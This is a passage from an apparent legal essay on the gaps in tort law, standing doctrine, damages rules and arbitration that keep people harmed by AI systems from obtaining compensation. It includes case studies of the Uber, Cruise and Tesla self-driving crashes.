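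A rental applicant has a concrete loss once a landlord sees her score and turns her down, and all nine Supreme Court justices would probably agree that she has standing to sue. The same should be true if the landlord runs the software itself and rejects her without sharing the score, because a score that its owner uses is poorly compared to a letter left in a drawer.

The majority also made it harder to enforce rules about disclosure. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy that left out the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned it but did not explain his rights. The jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken its disclosure duties to everyone in the class. The majority treated the violations as formatting errors and dismissed everyone's disclosure claims except Ramirez's, because there was no evidence that any other class member had opened the envelopes. Someone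 who receives a defective notice about AI would similarly have to show in federal court that a proper notice would have made some difference to her.

The ruling also weakened deterrence. At the appeals court's rate of about $4,900 a person, damages for 1,853 people come to roughly $9 million instead of $40 million. An earlier case suggests that smaller awards had little effect. TransUnion's software had matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with a woman on the list born in 1971. She sued in 2005 and ended up with $150,000. The jury added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices. According to Thomas, TransUnion afterwards required an exact match of names and changed "match" to "potential match," but still didn't compare birth dates.

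The economic account of liability supports the majority here, because a file that nobody sees does no harm. But the class left out everyone who hadn't asked for their file, including people who lost a loan over an alert and never found out. Awarding damages to all 8,185 class members would have made up for some of those missing claims, much as a damages multiplier would.

### Risks, and harms that everyone shares

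Tort law, like the federal courts, usually gives no remedy for a risk that never causes harm. Negligence requires actual damage. If an AI agent gets into a water company's controls and stops just short of poisoning the supply, the company may be able to claim the cost of securing its systems, but its customers ordinarily have no claim for damages. The damage requirement further limits Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses.

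TransUnion argued that a person can sue if the harm happens, and has nothing to sue over if it doesn't. That seems right for the reckless driver. It is less convincing if the harm would be hard to trace by the time it happened, or too large for the company to pay for.

Other harms have already happened but are spread so thinly that nobody has a distinct complaint. Suppose a firm fills the web with millions of machine-written pages of false medical advice. A man who follows the advice and ends up in hospital has an injury of his own, but everyone else finds the web slightly less reliable, and none of them is much worse off than the rest.

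Congress probably couldn't fix this by giving each American a right to clean information. In a footnote, Justice Kavanaugh discussed nearly the same example, a statute giving everyone a right to clean air and letting them sue any polluter, and said the Constitution bars such suits by people who have suffered no concrete harm. Justice Thomas's view might not help much either, because a duty to keep the information supply clean seems to be owed to the whole community.

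Tort law has an old category for such harms, public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or river. Traditionally, a private person can sue for damages only if her harm differs in kind from everyone else's; otherwise, the claim belongs to public officials. Officials have tried to extend public nuisance to lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. Free speech law would also be an obstacle to using it against false information.

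Yu and Hutson concluded that the results in federal court depend more on which harms existing statutes recognize than on where AI has done harm. That may be why they found no clear counterpart to disinformation in the court opinions.

### A death with nobody entitled to sue

Suppose the overdose from the AI-controlled insulin pump in the earlier example kills the patient in his sleep. The harm is concrete, but the person who suffered it can't sue. Under the traditional English rule, his claim ended when he died, and his death gave nobody else a claim. In 1846 Parliament allowed claims on behalf of a dead person's spouse, parents and children, and American states passed similar wrongful-death statutes.

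Those statutes generally list the relatives who can benefit. If the man was a retired widower with no children and no living parents, there may be nobody who qualifies, and a close friend or unmarried partner often doesn't. His estate can usually bring whatever claim he had before he died, for medical bills and pain, but a man who died in his sleep may have had neither. Some states let more distant heirs recover, or let the estate claim the money he would have saved.

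Under a 1990 Florida law, when medical negligence killed an unmarried adult, the patient's parents and any children aged 25 or over could not recover damages for their own grief. The legislature voted to repeal the law in 2025, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill, citing the cost of malpractice insurance.

Rules like these can make it cheaper for a company to kill someone than to injure them badly. An injured person who needs care for forty years has a claim worth millions, while the widower's death might cost the manufacturer little more than a funeral. Legislators could fix this by letting the estate claim a fixed sum for every wrongful death, regardless of which relatives survive, and this would raise no constitutional difficulty.

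### Duties that no individual can enforce

North Carolina's *Responsible Use Framework*, issued in August 2025, requires state agencies that use AI to notify the people it may affect, but disclaims creating any right that a person could enforce. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for someone claiming public benefits. It draws on 49 AI policy documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and on interviews with nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council.

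As of September 8, 2026, they found no rule in effect that gave the claimant a right to learn that AI was involved, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected. She could still see her case file and appeal a denial through the ordinary process of a county hearing, a state hearing and then court review. But if the agency never told her about the AI, she would have little reason to ask whether the AI had made a mistake.

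The state has done more to track its own systems. Its agencies must keep inventories of the AI they use, and its July 2026 roadmap made 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. One, due in March 2027, would have agencies disclose their use of AI in benefits decisions. But the roadmap is only advisory, and it names no statute or rule that would give claimants a legal right to what it promises.

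Gaikwad and colleagues explain that a governor can order agencies to make inventories, but a right to sue requires legislation, and two relevant bills have sat in committee since 2025. Complaint systems also need staff. One council member said the pace of some commitments depended on how many people were available to carry them out.

North Carolina lets some people sue over AI. If someone uses AI to make a realistic sexual image of a woman and shares it without her consent, she can sue for damages and a court order to destroy the image. A law against malicious individuals is probably easier to pass than one that lets people bring claims against the state's own agencies.

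The study included no interviews with claimants, covered only one report from each of the other states, and may have missed relevant laws outside its collection. It is good evidence of what the main policy documents offer a claimant, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost benefits because of AI.

A duty that exists only in executive policy is also easy to withdraw. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that a 2024 federal memorandum required notice when federal agencies used AI, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped the requirement. A Colorado statute passed in May 2026 gives consumers notice, correction and human review. Because these protections are in a statute, they should last longer, but only the attorney general can enforce them.

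Individuals may be unable to enforce even a duty set out in a federal statute. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), a patient, Julie Edwards, challenged South Carolina's decision to exclude Planned Parenthood from Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Federal law requires states to let Medicaid patients use any qualified provider. Edwards relied on Section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights.

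The Court held that the provider rule described a state duty that may benefit patients but did not clearly give them a right. It contrasted the rule with a nursing-home law that refers explicitly to residents' "right to be free from" restraints. It said that when a state breaks a funding condition, the usual remedy is for the federal government to withhold money. That remedy suits Edwards poorly, because a cut in Medicaid funding could hurt the patients the rule is meant to help.

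Vasser (2026), in a comment on *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, argues that the ruling prevents individuals from enforcing a vast range of federal statutes, including the rule that states must provide Medicaid with reasonable promptness. If Vasser is right, a patient whose application sits for months in a faulty automated queue could not use Section 1983 to enforce that rule. She might still have a constitutional claim or a state appeal.

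### Whether the limits are justified

Defenders of standing rules argue that courts exist to settle disputes between people who have something at stake. Justice Antonin Scalia summed up the test as "What's it to you?" On this view, a person who sues a company without having been injured is asking the judge to supervise it, which is the job of government officials. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that the executive branch has to choose which violations to pursue and, unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers, answers to voters for its choices.

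Another concern is that allowing such claims would bring too many lawsuits. At the credit reporting law's minimum of $100 a person, a willful error in ten million people's files would cost a company $1 billion, even if nobody outside the company ever saw the files. A company facing that bill might settle a weak case or stop offering a useful service.

That worry seems reasonable, but it mostly concerns the size of awards. Congress could cap the total award in a class action, as it has done in some other consumer statutes, without barring the claim. Beske, a law professor at American University, points out that fixed damages exist because some losses are hard to measure. Requiring proof of actual harm partly defeats that purpose.

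*The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* argues that the modern standing rules have no basis in the text, history or structure of the Constitution. Tyler (2025), in *Judicial Review and Legislative Power*, asks whether courts should return to a simpler rule, under which anyone with a cause of action has standing. Thomas's version would still bar people from suing over a duty owed to the public at large unless they had suffered some further harm, which answers much of the fear that anybody could sue anyone over anything.

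The U.S. Supreme Court also seems to defer to the legislature only when doing so limits who can sue. In *Medina*, the Court said that elected representatives should decide whether individuals may sue. In *TransUnion*, Congress had decided that individuals could sue, but the Court ruled that most of the plaintiffs could not. These rulings are consistent, because a federal plaintiff needs both permission from Congress and a constitutional injury, but both requirements reduce the number of people who can sue.

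Some people who lack standing in federal court can sue in state court instead, because state courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, even when they apply federal law. Thomas suggested that TransUnion might therefore gain little from its win. But some states have similar rules of their own, and a national class action is harder to run in a state court.

The argument that officials should handle enforcement is weakest when the government runs the software. If a North Carolina agency fails to tell a claimant about its AI, other parts of the same state government are mainly responsible for making it comply.

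## Claims that cost more to bring than they recover

Suppose a pharmacy's AI system misreads a prescription, and a woman takes four times the right dose. She spends a week in the hospital, and her bills, lost wages and pain come to $30,000. She knows what happened and has the right to sue, but she can't afford to pay a lawyer by the hour.

In the US, lawyers usually take injury cases for a contingency fee, a share of the money recovered, typically a third or a little more. A lawyer who loses gets no fee and usually also absorbs what he spent on the case. If he gives the woman a one-in-two chance of recovering $30,000, the expected recovery is $15,000 and his expected fee is $5,000. Hiring one technical expert to explain what went wrong with the software may cost more than that.

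Let *D* be the damages, *w* the chance of winning, *f* the lawyer's share of the damages, *C* the costs he advances and *T* the value of his time. If he wins, he recovers his costs from the award, so his expected profit is *wfD − (1 − w)C − T*. Suppose the expert and other costs come to $10,000, and the case takes 60 hours that the lawyer could bill elsewhere at $200 an hour. His expected profit on the overdose case is $5,000 − $5,000 − $12,000, a loss of $12,000. He would break even only if she had lost $102,000. If he took the case anyway and won, she would keep $10,000 after his fee and the costs.

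Most cases settle, which saves some of this expense. But the pharmacy's lawyers can also work out that a trial would cost the claimant more than it would recover, and they have little reason to offer much to someone who can't credibly threaten one.

### Whose injuries are worth less

Damages for lost earnings depend on what the injured person would have earned. The same overdose therefore produces a smaller claim if it disables a cleaner than if it disables a surgeon, and almost no lost earnings if it disables a retired person. A child has no earnings record, so an expert has to project one from averages, and the court discounts wages that are many years away. At a 3 percent discount rate, a $40,000 salary that a six-year-old would have earned at 22 is worth about $25,000 today. (A child who needs lifelong care is an exception, because the cost of care alone can run into millions.)

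The averages used to estimate lost earnings may differ by race and sex. In an example from PropertyCasualty360 (2022), an expert using the standard tables would put the lost future earnings of a manager who is killed at $2,069,865 if he was white and $1,666,297 if he was Black. Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, point out that this gives companies a reason to direct risks toward people whose injuries cost less. California has since barred courts from reducing lost-earnings awards because of race, ethnicity or gender.

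Many US states cap noneconomic damages, meaning money for pain, disfigurement and similar losses, particularly in medical malpractice cases. Shepherd (2014), in *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, gives an example with $50,000 in economic losses and $500,000 in noneconomic losses. Without a cap, a lawyer charging 33 percent expects a fee of $181,500. A $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages reduces the expected fee to $99,000, but the case costs just as much to bring.

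A cap on noneconomic damages should hurt people with low earnings most, since a larger share of their damages is noneconomic. Finley (2004), in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, found this pattern for women in jury verdicts. But the evidence on the effects of caps is mixed. Sharkey (2005) studied malpractice verdicts from counties in 22 states and found that caps had no statistically significant effect on total compensatory damages, possibly because lawyers put more effort into proving economic losses. Verdict data don't include cases that lawyers refused to take.

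Texas capped noneconomic damages in 2003. Paik, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Do the Elderly Fare in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, found that yearly payouts to adults under 65 fell about 70 percent, from about $160 million before the reform to $48 million in 2007. Payouts to older people fell about 65 percent, from about $40 million to $14 million. The cap seems to have closed off claims of every kind, with little sign that it affected older people more. Older people were already doing badly, accounting for 36 percent of hospital days but 10 percent of payouts from 1988 to 2007.

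Most malpractice caps protect only health care providers, so they might not limit what a patient could recover from the maker of an AI diagnostic tool. Her damages would still depend partly on what she earned.

### When the jury blames the injured person

A lawyer also has to guess how much of the fault a jury will assign to his client. Most US states reduce her damages by her share of the fault, and in many of them she gets nothing if that share reaches 50 or 51 percent. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, any fault at all usually defeats a negligence claim. If a jury decided that the woman who took the overdose was 20 percent to blame for not noticing the odd dose, she would get $24,000 in most states and nothing in Virginia.

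Jurors who knew about these rules could get around them by lowering a sympathetic person's share of the fault by a few points. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* with 199 Americans recruited online. Each read about two of four incidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. After learning that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

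Before a third round, the researchers taught about two thirds of the participants one rule with a sharp cutoff. Some learned a rule that bars victims from recovering anything if their share of fault is above a certain level, and others learned a rule about when one defendant must pay for another. The rest learned only rules that adjust payments in proportion to fault. A calculator showed everyone what their percentages meant in money.

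The cutoffs changed few answers. Only 10 of the 258 responses from people who had learned such a rule crossed its cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save the claim, while giving the same reasons as before. Across all four rules, the chance of a finding that favored the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

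The result is a little weaker than it sounds for rules that bar recovery, because many participants, such as those who found the victim blameless, had no reason to adjust the victim's share of fault. Of the 127 responses under the two rules of this kind, only 41 assigned a share that a modest reduction would have made low enough to allow recovery, and participants made that reduction in four of them. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with each other, so they may decide differently. Still, a lawyer in Virginia would be unwise to count on the jury's sympathy.

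The study also found a problem specific to AI. In the first round, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one accident. When they had to reassign that blame, they put at least part of it on the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses. Scaling up everyone's existing share would explain many of these shifts, but in 26 responses the victim or user took on more than that. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users each liable for all of the victim's damages. That would help when the user has no money, but not when blame shifts to the victim, because her own share would stay the same.

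### What malpractice cases show about refused claims

The best measurements of claims that are never brought come from medicine. They are not evidence about AI, but proving malpractice, like proving harm from AI, requires expensive experts and records that the other side holds.

For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, researchers reviewed the 1984 hospital records of 31,429 randomly chosen patients in New York State. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched those records with malpractice claims. Medical negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting, the estimated claim rate among patients injured by negligence was 1.53 percent, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2 percent. The estimate rests on only eight claims, but even at the top of that range, about 97 percent of the injured patients never filed one. At 1.53 percent, a court would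 have to multiply damages by about 65 to make up for the missing claims.

Statewide, there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but that ratio overstates how often negligently injured patients sued. Most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not classified as negligent injuries, and almost no patients with a good case sued.

Patients in the study weren't asked why they had not claimed, and many probably never learned that anyone had been negligent. To study those who did approach a lawyer, Shepherd emailed a survey in 2012 to 23,026 addresses, many out of date or belonging to lawyers in other fields, and 259 lawyers who mainly represented malpractice patients completed it. About 77 percent of them rejected more than nine in ten of the cases they screened. Half gave money as their main reason, either because the damages were too small or the case was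 too expensive. Nearly all the others said the evidence of negligence or causation was unclear.

Shepherd also asked for the smallest damages that would make a case worth taking.

| Chance of winning | Median minimum damages | Chance × damages | Expected fee at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | $237,500 | $79,000 |
| 51% | $500,000 | $255,000 | $85,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $83,000 |

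The lawyers' answers closely fit the investment model. They wanted an expected fee of around $80,000 whatever the odds of winning, and they estimated that winning a case at trial costs about $97,000 on average. By that standard, the woman with the overdose would not find a malpractice lawyer even if she were certain to win.

Shepherd concludes that 95 percent of malpractice victims would find it extremely hard to get a lawyer unless their damages were well above what is typical for their injury. This is probably too strong. She compared the $250,000 threshold with the median payments insurers had made for each type of injury, and most of those medians were below it. People had therefore pursued these smaller claims, and some lawyers must have expected larger payments or found cases that were cheaper to bring. Her trend data are more persuasive. Between the late 1980s and 2010, the number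 of payments under $250,000 fell by more than half, after adjusting for inflation, while the number of larger payments stayed about the same.

The lawyers who answered Shepherd's survey may have been unusually worried about their business, and Shepherd could not calculate a response rate. But the result was similar in an earlier RAND survey, where 53 percent of malpractice lawyers said they would automatically reject a case worth less than $250,000.

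### Ways to make a small claim worth bringing

A class action spreads costs across everyone in the class. A $50,000 expert is too expensive for one person with a $5,000 claim, but costs $5 each for 10,000 people. Class actions work best when one flaw hurt everyone in the same way, as the tenants' lawyers said SafeRent's score did. If the pharmacy's software had made a different mistake with each patient, a court would have to examine each prescription, dose and injury separately, and would probably refuse to let the patients sue as a class.

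Legislators can also set fixed awards, known as statutory damages, like those in the credit reporting law. Illinois's biometric privacy law, passed in 2008, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. A person can recover $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook settled a class action under the law over its photo-tagging software for $650 million.

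Fixed awards can grow out of proportion. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion if every fingerprint scan by its workers counted as a separate violation. Illinois amended the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery. A company may also be unable to pay. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition service from photos it copied off the web, settled by promising the class a 23 percent stake in its value. The Illinois law covers only biometric data, so it doesn't help people wrongly labeled bad tenants by software.

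Fee-shifting can make a small claim worth a lawyer's time. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyer, but many civil rights and consumer statutes make a losing defendant pay the claimant's lawyer too. The court generally bases that fee on hours worked, so a lawyer can earn $50,000 from a $5,000 claim. Ordinary negligence claims have no such rule. Even under these statutes, the lawyer has to win something lasting. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court denied fees to drivers who had won a preliminary order against a Virginia law, because the state then repealed the law, which ended the case. An agency that switches off a faulty AI system partway through a lawsuit may therefore owe the claimants' lawyers nothing.

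People on low incomes may qualify for free help from a legal aid organization. The Legal Services Corporation is the largest funder of civil legal aid in the US. Its latest survey of unmet need, *The Justice Gap* (2022), is based on interviews with about 5,000 adults and data from the organizations the corporation funds. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Of those who had not sought help for a problem, 46 percent gave cost as a reason. The survey covers all kinds of civil problems, including evictions and family disputes, so it shows how scarce lawyers are but not how many torts go unclaimed.

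In 2026, an individual had to earn no more than $19,950 a year to qualify for help from the legal aid organizations that the Legal Services Corporation funds, and those organizations turned away 49 percent of eligible people who asked, according to the corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). Congress gave the corporation $540 million for the year, and the White House has proposed ending its grants. Organizations that take this money may not bring class actions, and they generally have to leave a case to private lawyers if it could produce a fee. They can take such a case if private lawyers have refused it, but few have the money for technical experts.

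Litigation funders are investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for part of any money it recovers. If the case fails, the claimant usually owes them nothing. A funder that puts in $100,000 and wants to triple its money needs $300,000 from the winnings, so it has no reason to fund a single claim worth $30,000, though it might fund a thousand of them together. It also has little reason to fund a case that seeks only a corrected record or an order to stop the harm, because there would be no money to share.

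### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Most of these remedies depend on people suing together, and a company can often prevent that with its terms of service. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. A class waiver, usually part of the same clause, makes each customer bring her claim alone.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause that barred class actions against a couple who were disputing $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, a group of merchants showed that suing individually made no financial sense, because the expert analysis they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and none of them could recover more than $38,549. The Court enforced the class-action waiver anyway, holding that the merchants still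 had the right to pursue their claims even if doing so was "not worth the expense involved in proving a statutory remedy."

A person who never agreed to an arbitration clause is usually not bound by it. A pedestrian has no contract with a taxi company, and a rejected tenant may have none with the firm that scored him. But people accept so many terms of service that a clause may apply to them unexpectedly. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed up his biography with that of a similarly named convicted terrorist. Although his complaint was about what other people would read, the court paused the case for arbitration in October 2024, as Nguyen and colleagues record.

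Lawyers for consumers and workers responded with mass arbitration. Many arbitration clauses require the company to pay most of the fees for each case, which costs little when few people file. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after more than 75,000 Echo speaker users filed arbitration demands over recordings by its Alexa voice assistant.

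Companies have since found ways to resist mass arbitration. Some have rewritten their terms so that arbitrators hear large groups of claims in batches, which can leave later claimants waiting for years. Samsung declined to pay about $4 million in arbitration fees when tens of thousands of people accused it of violating the Illinois law by scanning faces in their photos, and in 2024 a federal appeals court refused to make it pay. Mass arbitration also covers only people who sign up, so, like the collective action against Workday, it misses anyone who doesn't know they were harmed.

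### Whether AI legal help makes claiming cheaper

AI might directly lower the cost of bringing a claim. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of Joe, whose airline won't refund a canceled $50 flight. He won't pay a lawyer $500 to get it back, but he might pay an AI service $10. His threat to file is then believable, so he can hold out for a better settlement. AI could also help people recognize an injury, because a person can describe what happened to her and ask whether she has a claim.

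*The New Pro Se* (2026) links generative AI to a surge in self-representation ("pro se" means without a lawyer) in federal civil cases. The extra filings show only that starting a case has become easier. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the usual tests of legal AI don't measure how well it helps people who have no lawyer. A model could do well on law exam questions and still fail to ask a client about the email that would decide her case. Shepherd cites a study from before these tools existed in which malpractice claimants succeeded 5.5 percent of the time without a lawyer and 34 percent of the time with one, though lawyers also pick the stronger cases.

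In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal costs after he filed a brief full of invented cases. Even a small risk of such a penalty would leave Joe worse off with his $10 adviser. He would also struggle to hold the adviser responsible. Amir and colleagues note that many providers disclaim liability in their terms, and that start-ups serving thousands of users may have too little money to pay for a systematic error. They argue, without measurements, for liability insurance to cover such losses, with higher premiums for services that make more mistakes.

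AI can also help the lawyers who now turn small cases away. If it cut the work on the overdose case from 60 hours to 15, the damages needed to break even would fall from $102,000 to $48,000. Many more injured people could then find a lawyer, but a woman with $30,000 at stake still could not unless the expert and other costs also fell from $10,000 to $4,000.

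## Pedestrians and passengers injured by self-driving cars

If tort law works for any injury caused by AI, it should work for a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. She knows that she is hurt and can usually see what hit her. The car's cameras and sensors record the crash, the company that runs the car has money or insurance, and courts have dealt with road accidents for more than a century. She is far better placed to seek a remedy than a job applicant who never learns that software screened him.

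Seeking compensation works fairly well for people with severe injuries and for the close relatives of people who die. Cruise, a robotaxi company, reportedly paid one pedestrian in San Francisco at least $8 million, more than three times what SafeRent paid to settle with a class of tenants. But the public has learned little from these payments about how the cars fail. Someone with a minor injury, such as a sprained wrist, may get nothing, and there may be no payment when a person who dies has no close family.

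### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed her at 39 mph. She was 49 and, according to the local fire department, had no home address. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

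The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 350 feet from her. Braking as hard as its software allowed, the car could have stopped in about 100 feet.

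But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then labeled her a bicycle for a while. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking toward the car's lane. It kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the lane next to the car's.

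The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. After that second, a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to lessen the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

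WLRN (2018) reported that Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within ten days, and The Drive described the terms as confidential. The NTSB report came out 20 months later, so the family settled before they could have read its account of the software. The settlement may still have been good for them. Uber had good reason to avoid a trial, but a trial was risky for the family too. An Arizona jury could have reduced the damages because Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood and had crossed where there were signs against crossing.

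Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked its videos of operators at work. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

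After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep tracking objects whose labels had changed and to brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision. It's hard to say how much the settlement influenced these changes, since Uber also faced a federal investigation and worldwide publicity. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from the NTSB. Federal law bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, but lawyers can learn from it and can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports as evidence.

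### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet at about 7 mph.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the federal prosecutors' announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning and left out the dragging. They tried to show a video that included the dragging, but a technical problem kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report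 that afternoon also omitted it. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but another report, ten days after the crash, still didn't correct the account. California's utilities commission, which had given Cruise its taxi permit, alleged that the company had covered up the dragging for more than two weeks, according to Fortune (2024).

The dragging was also central to the woman's claim. A robotaxi has little chance of avoiding somebody thrown in front of it, so the human driver was probably mostly to blame for the first impact, and the best case against Cruise concerned what its car did after it stopped. If this crash had attracted less attention, an injured woman with only Cruise's written report to go on might have concluded that she could blame only a driver who had disappeared.

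A person injured by a self-driving car can collect less if a human driver who shares the blame flees, even if she has a good case against the company. In California, a negligent company generally owes all of an injured person's economic losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury put 60 percent of the blame on the driver who fled, she would probably never collect that share of her pain and suffering damages.

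Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024). Neither side made the settlement date public. Cruise's payments to public bodies were smaller.

| Who was paid | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| The injured woman | $8 million to $12 million (reported) | Her injuries |
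| US government, through NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US government, in the criminal case | $500,000 | A false report |
| State of California, through its utilities commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |

State and federal penalties against Cruise totaled about $2.1 million, all for what it failed to tell officials and none for dragging the woman. None of that money went to her. Her own claim brought her roughly four to six times as much.

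Public enforcement probably did more to change Cruise, though. California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. General Motors cut the unit's budget by $1 billion, replaced most of its managers and stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise ran a safety compliance program and met other conditions for three years. Under NHTSA's consent order, Cruise also disclosed that it had amended four other crash reports that had left out necessary details about what its software had done, so anyone hurt in those crashes would have had less information to support a claim.

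### Tesla and the distracted driver

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) steer, accelerate and brake, but the person in the driver's seat is supposed to keep watching the road. Tesla can therefore blame the driver for a crash, a defense that a company running driverless taxis doesn't have. If the defense works, an injured pedestrian has to rely on whatever insurance the driver bought.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a couple standing beside their parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Its share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million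 for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The plaintiffs struggled to get the car's recording of the crash. They accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the last seconds, which their own forensic expert eventually recovered. According to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there.

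The plaintiffs may still lose some or all of the award. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, argues that the verdict would wrongly make carmakers liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general may be right about the law, but he has taken the carmaker's side over a death in his own state, which is a reason not to assume that officials will seek a remedy for injured people who can't sue.

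A family in Texas now faces a similar problem getting data. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla left the road in Katy, crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. Within days, Tesla's head of AI wrote on X that the driver had overridden the self-driving software by flooring the accelerator, and that the car had reached 73 mph. In ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026), the family's lawyer said Tesla clearly had the crash data: "We would like to see it. We don't have it." If Tesla's account is correct, the company has a strong defense, but it argued its case in public before the family could check the figures.

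### What a confidential settlement hides

Cases like *Benavides* seldom reach a verdict. Tesla faced about a dozen suits over its driving software when it settled one of them in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). It had won a trial in Southern California the year before. Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million. If it had accepted, the public would probably have seen much less of the evidence.

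Tesla has since settled at least two cases over deaths. In 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway, where she had left her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and settled in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026) describes another confidential settlement that September, over a car on Autopilot that failed to detect a stationary emergency vehicle. That settlement avoided a jury trial on whether Tesla had misled people about what Autopilot could do.

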